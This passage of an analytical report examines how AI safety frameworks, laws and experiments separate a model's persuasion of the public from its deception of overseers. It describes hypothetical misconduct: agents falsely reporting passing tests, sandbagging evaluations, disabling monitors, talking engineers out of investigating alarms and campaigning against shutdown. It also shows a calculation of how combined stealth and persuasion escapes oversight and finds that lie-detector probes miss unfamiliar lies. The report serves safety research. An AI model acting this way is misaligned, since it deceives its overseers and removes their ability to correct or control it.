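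Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) makes the division explicit. It lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks, under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

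Evading oversight falls under misalignment, which version 3.1 merges with the risks of AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold there combines situational awareness with stealth, the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches it if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards.

The two thresholds have quite different consequences:

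| | Harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Which uses need approval | Releases outside Google | Releases outside Google and high-risk uses inside it |
| Typical safeguards | Safety training, user verification, account moderation, fixing ways around the model's refusals | Limiting what the model can reach, monitoring and escalation, auditing, alignment training |
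| Argument for safety | A safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk |
| Protection against theft of the model | A specified level, aimed partly at insiders and well-resourced criminals | Whatever level the company judges adequate |

Most of these differences make sense given who is supposed to be causing the harm. Verifying a user's identity may stop a propagandist but not a model that misbehaves while working for an honest engineer, and restricting an agent's access to files does little about a chatbot that a campaign is using to mislead voters. In judging misuse, Google DeepMind also considers whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since a propagandist could switch to one of those. It doesn't list this as a factor for misalignment, and a rival's stealthy model wouldn't make a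 company any safer if its own model were evading its monitors.

Under the misalignment rules, Google DeepMind may accept a model that has reached the stealth threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations needed to cause significant harm. The misuse rules have no equivalent exception, which is reasonable because the bad intentions would be the user's.

A model's willingness to help such a user does matter. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade people of harmful things, including requests about mass murder. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics. All three models are about a year old, and the tests measured whether they tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded.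 Training a model to refuse such requests would reduce the danger from users without reducing the model's ability to persuade people for its own reasons.

Version 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's public list at the end of July 2026, and the company kept the same division in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation under misuse and covers loss of control in a separate part. According to the summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth and situational-awareness threshold. The summary also mentions thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not the one for manipulation.

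This doesn't show that Argon is better at hiding than at manipulating. The stealth threshold is for significant harm and the manipulation threshold is for severe harm, so a model could approach the stealth threshold first even if hiding and manipulating relied on a single ability.

### Different skills or different culprits?

Google DeepMind seems to have changed the categories based on who causes the harm, and there is little sign that evidence about skills prompted the change. It had already divided its framework into misuse and deceptive alignment in February 2025. Seven months later, it added a threshold for manipulation and placed it under misuse. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced version 3.0 for the company, presented the change as an expansion of its risk domains.

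Version 3.1's reasons are also about harm. To explain how well it should protect a manipulative model from theft, Google DeepMind writes that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Those are good reasons to treat manipulation differently from a cyberattack, but they would apply equally if the same skill let a model both manipulate voters and deceive its overseers. The company also expects its assessments to involve abilities used across the domains, such as reasoning and using software tools.

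The manipulation experiments couldn't have justified the separation either, because they didn't measure stealth. They also fit the misuse category less well than one might expect. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced them by writing that "we need to know it can't be misused to harmfully manipulate people". But Akbulut and colleagues studied the model as the manipulator and left out the use of AI to write material for other kinds of influence campaign, which is an obvious form of misuse. The researchers gave the model its hidden goal, but a model with the same goal of its own could have had the same conversations, with the same measured effect on participants.

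Experience with testing may have played some part. Persuasion tests need thousands of human participants, while a test like the one with the angry email needs an agent and a computer, and Phuong's team had already kept the two apart in 2024. The finding that results in one domain don't predict results in another is also a reason to test manipulation separately. But these are arguments about how to run tests, and tests that require very different equipment can still measure related skills. Google DeepMind may also have unpublished evidence, but outsiders would find it hard to check because the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out.

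Sorting risks by whether the user or the model is at fault is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it works less well when a model manipulates people without being asked. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rishane Dassanayake and colleagues on manipulation attacks by misaligned AI. If a model working inside Google persuaded an engineer that an alarm was false, no user would be misusing it, and the safeguards for manipulation wouldn't apply because they cover only releases outside the company. The definition of stealth would cover this case if talking an engineer out of an investigation counts as circumventing oversight, but testers who think of stealth as a matter of logs and monitors might not test for it.

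The falsehood task from 2024 has no obvious place in the new arrangement. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics. The closest to lying is making false promises, and none requires the model to maintain a false story under questioning. The stealth definition covers getting past oversight by any means, without singling out lies. An agent that falsely reports a passing test would need to maintain its story when a sceptical developer questions it. A model could be good at this without reaching the manipulation threshold, because deceiving one developer falls far short of systematically changing people's beliefs.

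## How other companies and lawmakers sort the two

OpenAI, like Google DeepMind, once tested lying as part of persuasion and later separated the two. It then removed persuasion from its main safety framework. The EU and California wrote rules that distinguish lying from persuasion in different ways.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. A model's persuasion rating was low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium if it matched a typical newspaper op-ed. The rating was high if the model could compete with a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against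 their own interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards were added.

OpenAI's persuasion category included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. But the rating depended on how persuasive a model's content was, so it isn't clear how OpenAI would have rated a model that wrote unpersuasive op-eds but could lie to an engineer for weeks. A model's ability to evade attempts to shut it down came under autonomy instead. OpenAI gave practical reasons for its grouping, such as keeping the list short, and warned that the categories might not be independent, so the grouping wasn't evidence that persuasion and deception are one skill.

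OpenAI reported results from three persuasion tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In ChangeMyView, a model replied to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human raters compared its replies with replies people had written. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist trying to get money from a second model. In MakeMeSay, a model had to get a second model to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion.

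MakeMePay and MakeMeSay involved a hidden aim, while ChangeMyView required only an open argument. A gap between the scores would not by itself show that hiding an aim takes a separate skill, because ChangeMyView also had human judges instead of a model as the target, and a single reply instead of a conversation. None of the tests required the model to keep its story consistent with records that a suspicious overseer could check.

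### Persuasion leaves, deception stays

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the trial version in April 2025, tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where content came from. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added that it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and would investigate misuse.

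The framework still covered deception, under a new group of "research categories" for abilities that did not yet qualify for tracking. One of these is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use. If a model sandbags, OpenAI promises to find a way around it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. Another category, undermining safeguards, includes a model deceiving people, colluding with the models that oversee it, and planting flaws in the safeguards' code. A third, long-range autonomy, includes manipulating people when a cyberattack requires it. OpenAI therefore continued to cover the kinds of influence that could help a model defeat security, but mostly dropped influence over the public from the framework.

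There is good reason to keep sandbagging as a category, whatever skill it involves, because it can invalidate every other test. A model could, for example, score low on persuasion by deceiving its testers about how persuasive it is.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected expert reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as models were getting closer to posing them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called "downgrading deception" a mistake given models' growing persuasive power. He seems to have treated deception and persuasion as one capability, although the new framework mentions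 deception by name.

An AI safety researcher who asked for anonymity defended the change, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. OpenAI had three tests, but its criterion is that tests should closely track the potential for severe harm, and getting a model to say a codeword, as one test required, is very different from swinging an election.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a stronger objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He suspected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion because its harms are neither immediate nor impossible to undo. He argued that an extremely persuasive AI could talk people out of undoing those harms and convince them that it wasn't very persuasive. It might be able to convince other AIs too. If he is right, persuasion at that level is a way of escaping oversight, and a framework that tracks escape from oversight but not persuasion misses one of the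 ways it can happen. The argument is much weaker for a model that gets a few percent more people to sign a petition, as Gemini 3 Pro did. However, the framework is meant to prepare for abilities that models don't have yet.

Like OpenAI, many companies left persuasion out of their policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its December 2025 table of the threats each policy covers lists manipulation only for Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

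Anthropic's policy covered weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and cyber operations. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought this ability was too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The policy addressed deception indirectly, through a promise that if a model could automate enough AI research, Anthropic would explain how it was controlling the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

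xAI divided risks into malicious use and loss of control. Its August 2025 framework measured loss of control with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The framework considered a model acceptable if it was dishonest less than half the time. This limit is lenient, and it applies to a model's propensity to lie rather than its capability to do so.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) presented as an explanation of how it meets new laws. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks but sets no level at which OpenAI must act. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring use after release may work better than testing beforehand.

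Evading oversight falls under loss of control, which does have levels, though most of them are also exploratory. At the first level, a model deceives people only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. At the second, it can reliably evade many detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.

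### Where the EU Code puts a lie to a developer

The four risks in OpenAI's new document match those in the EU's Code of Practice, which probably explains why OpenAI lists manipulation again. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed all of it, but xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

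That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists abilities to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and abilities to "evade human oversight" as separate entries among the capabilities that could create large-scale risks. But its glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, "including" behaviour to achieve goals that involve evading oversight. It gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Under this definition, much of the second entry also belongs to the first.

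The overlap may also extend to concealment. According to the glossary, "including" introduces the minimum a term covers. An agent that undermines oversight by deleting a log therefore appears to count as deceiving people under the Code, even if nobody forms a false belief.

The entries are consistent with each other because they are possible sources of risk, and one behaviour can involve several of them. Companies have to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate risks, although the Code lists deception as a possible cause of both. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

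Where a lie to a developer belongs therefore depends on who the developer is and what the lie is for:

- An agent reports that a failing test passed, and a developer ships a faulty app. This is deception if it happens systematically, but probably neither loss of control nor harmful manipulation.
- An agent tells the same lie so that the developer won't notice it has disabled a monitor. This is a loss-of-control risk.
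- A model convinces an executive that it has passed its safety tests and is ready for release. This is a loss-of-control risk, and also harmful manipulation if the executive counts as a high-stakes decision-maker.

The Code doesn't define "high-stakes decision-maker". It describes harmful manipulation as a risk "from enabling" such distortion, the same wording it uses for weapons and cyberattacks, where the worry is mostly about people misusing a model. A company could cite that wording to argue that manipulation by the model itself belongs in another category, although the wording doesn't limit the risk to misuse and companies should interpret doubtful cases in good faith under the Code. OpenAI's definition has a narrower emphasis. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion, and it doesn't mention decision-makers.

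A company that signs the safety chapter can't drop manipulation as OpenAI did in 2025. For both risks, it has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. This seems hard to do for manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, describes levels for automated AI research and sabotage but leaves the manipulation level blank. OpenAI's document has no manipulation level either, which appears to fall short of the Code. However, OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, so the version that regulators receive may contain one.

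### Deceiving the developer under California law

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), a model's deception of its developer can be a reportable event in itself. The law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

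To count, the deception has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, but nobody has to be hurt. A model that secretly underperforms on a test of its bioweapons knowledge might count, because the testers didn't design that test to provoke deception.

The "frontier developer" is the company that trained the model, so this provision doesn't apply if a coding agent deceives a programmer at another firm. That incident is reportable only if it meets another part of the definition, for example if people lose control of the model and someone is injured.

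The law barely covers swaying the public. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The crimes include theft by false pretence, so a large enough fraud could qualify, but a campaign would not qualify just because it changed an election result.

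Companies have to follow their own published frameworks, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check that they do. ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular problem for deception, because developers can report only what they discover. If two companies were each deceived ten times by their own models, and one noticed nine cases while the other noticed three, the second would have fewer to report and would look safer, even though its monitoring was worse.

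### What the choice of category changes

| | Who tests | What happens if a model can sway the public | What happens if a model can deceive its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI, with some outside tests of tracked capabilities | Nothing under the framework; OpenAI enforces its usage rules | Safeguards must withstand it, if the model is also highly capable in a tracked area |
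| EU Code | The company and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators | The company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | The same |
| SB 53 | Whoever the company's framework provides for | Nothing specific | A report, if the model actually does it and the conditions above apply |

The category also affects which specialists design the test. METR's template suggests testing for manipulation with studies of persuasive writing and propaganda, and for loss of control with tests of stealth and situational awareness. Testers who treat lying to engineers as loss of control, as Google DeepMind does, may never have a person question the agent.

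In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. At the critical level, its 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A cyber rating that high also brings the rule on undermining safeguards into effect, so Astra's ability to deceive its overseers would matter too. No persuasion score could trigger either requirement, because persuasion is not a tracked category.

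Some cases fit none of the categories well. A model might use only true statements to persuade an engineer that a monitor is too expensive to keep running. California's deception provision wouldn't cover this because the model used no deceptive techniques, but the loss of oversight is the same as if it had lied. A model might also campaign, unasked, against a law that would let the government shut it down. OpenAI's usage rules would do little to prevent this, because there is no user to ban.

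Separate tests can also miss a model that is moderately good at both. Suppose that a company acts only when a model succeeds in at least half of its attempts on a stealth test or a persuasion test. A model gets past the monitor 40% of the time, and when the monitor does catch it, it talks the engineer out of investigating 40% of the time. It passes both tests as safe, but escapes oversight in $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 64\%$ of attempts. To keep a model with equal scores from escaping more than half of the time, the company would have to act at the score $t$ for which

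$$1-(1-t)^2 = 0.5,$$

which is about 29% on each test. That calculation assumes that the persuasion test resembles a conversation with an engineer who has just seen an alarm, and a test based on op-eds or farm subsidies does not.

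## What training and model internals show

Company frameworks and laws classify persuasion and deception mostly by the harm each might do, so their categories are poor evidence about the skills behind them. Training experiments could give better evidence if they distinguish a model that has become better at deceiving from one that has only become more willing to deceive.

### Training models to persuade voters

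*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with political statements, chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

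Larger models were more persuasive, and training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 percentage points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, even though they are probably the same size. That is slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computing power. The likely cause is post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills.

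The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training themselves. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had no significant effect on persuasion. In the other, they trained a separate reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older and far larger GPT-4o.

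The most successful persuasion training in the study used a reward model to select the persuader's replies and left the persuader unchanged. Without the reward model, the persuader would lie to a developer exactly as often, and as well, as it did before. This method's results therefore can't show whether learning to persuade carries over to deceiving overseers. The imitation training did change the persuader, but didn't make it more persuasive.

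Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques from research on political persuasion, reframing an issue in moral terms and "deep canvassing", did worse than that basic instruction. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions.

Many of those claims were wrong. A model with web search rated 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose:

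| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a large Llama model to make things up | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average condition.

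The fact-checking couldn't show whether the models took any of these claims to be false. A model that gives 22 facts in a nine-minute chat will probably include some that it recalls imperfectly. The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether falsehood itself persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues told the Llama model to use fabricated information, and it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims. This evidence isn't strong, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it barely tested how persuasive a determined liar could be.

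If this is right, this kind of persuasion training would make a model careless about facts. Its reports to developers might become less reliable, but carelessness wouldn't help it get a false report past someone who checks. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and AI has since out-persuaded expert humans, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

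In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose the message they preferred from each pair. The models then learned to reproduce the winning messages and the reasoning that led to them. In a second version of the training, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

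GPT-4o then compared the messages with the product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles behind them, and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. These are the results for the second version:

| | Audience preference over untrained model (points above 50%) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
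| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound much bigger than the absolute ones. For example, they report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, whose rate went from 2.3% to 2.6%. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, the number of deceptive pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to be chance.

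Llama's posts became more engaging and less often false. Learning to win an audience therefore doesn't have to make a model less truthful, although the drop in false posts is only borderline significant. Llama started with more disinformation than Qwen had after training, so it also had more room to improve.

The gains in persuasion were probably real, at least for sales. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after, and the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

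It is less clear that the models were lying. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The first could be a plausible guess and the second a rounded number. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, so the increase does show that they behaved differently under that instruction. Showing deliberate deception would also require evidence that the models recognised the claims as unsupported.

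The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so a model could win them over with a made-up detail and face no penalty. The training therefore gave the models no practice at keeping a story consistent with records.

Some persuasive skill carries over to new listeners. Cheng and You trained their small model against a Llama listener, then tested it on Mistral and Qwen listeners. Training raised its average gain over three rounds from 1.34 to 1.67 points with the Mistral listener, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with the Qwen listener. All three listeners had the same task, stating a position on a debate topic, so these results are far from showing that the skill would work on a developer.

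### Does dishonesty spread?

If a model learns to be dishonest with one audience, that inclination might transfer to other audiences, even if the model's lies remain clumsy.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compared models in four roles: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of items. A second model played a naive listener. They scored deception by how much further the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth:

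$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right),$$

where $\phi$ lists the true facts (1 for true, 0 for false), $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of things the speaker said. Suppose that a buyer starts out 50% sure about each of five features of a house, so that the total distance from the truth is 2.5. The seller tells the truth about three features, lies that there is a garage and omits the fifth. If the buyer becomes 90% sure of everything the seller said, the distance is now $3 \times 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.7$.

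The measure scores a seller who lied about the garage as less deceptive than one who said nothing, because the buyer is better informed overall. It also does not account for intention. Even so, it matched human judgments better than the four alternatives, with a correlation of 0.79 across 60 conversations.

The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and compared Llama models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

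| | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, before | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Smaller Llama, after | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Larger Llama, before | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Larger Llama, after | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The same training made the larger model far more misleading as a house seller but less misleading as a nutritionist. Abdulhai and colleagues describe tuned models as often becoming more deceptive in strategic tasks, but these models did so only when selling houses. The untuned model may have been too bad at selling to mislead anyone, in which case part of the increase reflects greater skill. Either way, a model's behaviour with one audience poorly predicted its behaviour with another.

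Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the smaller model mislead buyers less. The best version scored 0.11 for deception, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary tuned model. They trained and scored it only on house sales, so the result doesn't show whether it also became more honest with patients or donors, let alone developers. Another version, trained only on how well it did at the task, scored 0.44, about the same as the untuned model. But it also did worse at the task, so it can't show what successful persuasion training would do.

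The best evidence that dishonesty spreads comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They trained four open models on wrong answers to medical, mathematical or coding questions. This made the models more dishonest on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI used in its framework, even though MASK is unrelated to those subjects. Training on subtle errors often increased dishonesty about as much as training on severe ones.

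The researchers also mixed wrong medical answers into a larger set of good training data. With only 1% of the data bad, the rate of dishonesty was about 30 percentage points higher than the original model's for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. But more training of any kind can undo some of what a developer taught a model, and in a comparison with the original models, that effect would be wrongly attributed to the bad data. Cutting the bad data from 50% to 1% reduced the dishonesty only modestly, as one would expect if something else caused part of the increase. A copy trained only on the good data would be a better baseline. Liu and colleagues describe such a control but measure the changes against the original models.

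In another experiment, they trained models on conversations liked by simulated users with biased preferences. These models became more dishonest on MASK than models trained on conversations liked by ordinary users. This is closer to persuasion training, because the model is learning to win people's approval and the dishonesty appears on a separate test.

In all of these experiments, Liu and colleagues measured how inclined a model is to lie. A model that starts contradicting itself after reading bad medical advice has had no practice at making anyone believe what it says. The inclination could still matter a great deal where nobody checks a model's reports.

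Persuasion training might also spread dishonesty indirectly. After El and Zou's training, 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation. If a developer trained another model on those posts, the share of disinformation would fall within the 1–5% range that Liu and colleagues warn about. But a made-up casualty figure in the training data may well do less damage than bad medical advice, and nobody in these studies trained a model on such posts.

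### The missing experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues, El and Zou, Cheng and You, and Abdulhai and colleagues do not report testing whether a persuasion-trained model is honest with its developers. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, checked only what models told participants.

A good test would compare three groups of copies of the same model. The first group would earn a reward for every point by which it changed people's opinions about public policy. The second would get the same training but lose reward for false claims. The third would learn something unrelated to persuasion, such as mathematics. Every copy would then do a coding job in which one test fails, write a report, and answer questions from a developer who can read the log.

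Each copy would do this under two sets of instructions. With no mention of deception, the share of copies' reports that hide the failure measures inclination. With an order to hide the failure, the share of attempts that fool the developer measures skill. The results could come out in several ways:

| Compared with the mathematics copies | What has probably carried over |
|---|---|
| Persuaders hide the failure more often unprompted, but fool the developer no more often when told to | Inclination |
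| Both kinds of persuader fool the developer more often when told to | Skill at persuasion, since one kind never earned anything for falsehoods |
| Only the persuaders without a penalty for false claims fool the developer more often | Practice at making false claims |
| No difference | Nothing that this test can detect |

About 290 attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%. The researchers would have to spread these attempts over several training runs, and would probably need more attempts, because a quirk of a single run could look like an effect of persuasion training. The experiment would be fairly cheap if language models played the audience and the developer. But the training has to work on real people too, because a copy that had learned only to exploit the simulated audience would reveal little about persuasion.

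### How a linear probe works

Researchers can also look for shared machinery inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the capability formulas. To build a lie detector, researchers record activations while a model lies and while it answers honestly, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the lies and low for the honest answers. The probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't affect what the model does.

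Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher value than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A score well below 0.5 means that the probe detects a real difference but tends to give honest answers the higher values.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, built probes for persuasion from about 100 examples of each kind, taken from conversations written by GPT-4o. One probe predicted whether the listener had been persuaded, and others predicted the listener's personality and the persuader's strategy. On other AI-written conversations, the first probe reached an AUROC of 1 by the second-to-last turn. In conversations where people asked each other to donate to charity, it performed best around the middle, where most of the persuasion happened. It also misclassified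 friendly endings as successful persuasion. In one conversation, its estimate jumped when the two wished each other a nice day, even though the listener had refused to donate.

The probed model, a small Llama, took no part in these conversations and only read what people and GPT-4o had written. The probes therefore show that a model reading a conversation can represent whether someone in it is being persuaded. They don't show what happens inside a model while it persuades someone, so finding the same activity in a lying model would be weak evidence that lying and persuading are one capability.

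### Lie detectors that fail on new lies

Deception probes usually read the internals of the model that is lying. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several, including one that reads the model after it is asked whether its last response was deceptive. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that this probe separated deceptive from ordinary responses almost perfectly.

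Such probes do much worse on unfamiliar lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven sets that differ in what the model lies about and why. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of the sets, using the model Mistral Small 3.1. These are AUROC scores from an early layer. The last two columns are for probes that read the model after the follow-up question, so they differ only in their training data:

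| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in a game of convincing the user | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

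The activations contain enough information to separate each kind of lie from honest answers, but a probe that works for one kind often fails for another. More complicated probes didn't help much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzed 2,000 probes and reached a similar conclusion. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.03, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.11.

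Even the high scores in the last column may not come from detecting deception. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined the set in which models deny hazardous knowledge. For one Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials such as "I do not know the answer." A rule that labels every such denial a lie gets an AUROC of 0.92 without using the model's internals. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on the same set. Reversing its scores would give 0.88, so the probe may have been responding largely to the same wording but treating these denials as a sign of honesty.

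To get around this, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that consisted of exactly the same sentence. To build a new detector, they gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denial after each. Because the denial never varied, the detector had to rely on a difference between the questions, ideally whether the model could answer them. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four benchmark models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

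None of this would make a dependable monitor yet. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught at least half the lies on any model.

### Shared context or shared skill

If a probe trained on lies to developers also responded when a model was persuading voters, the model might be using one skill for both, or the probe might be detecting something else the two situations have in common.

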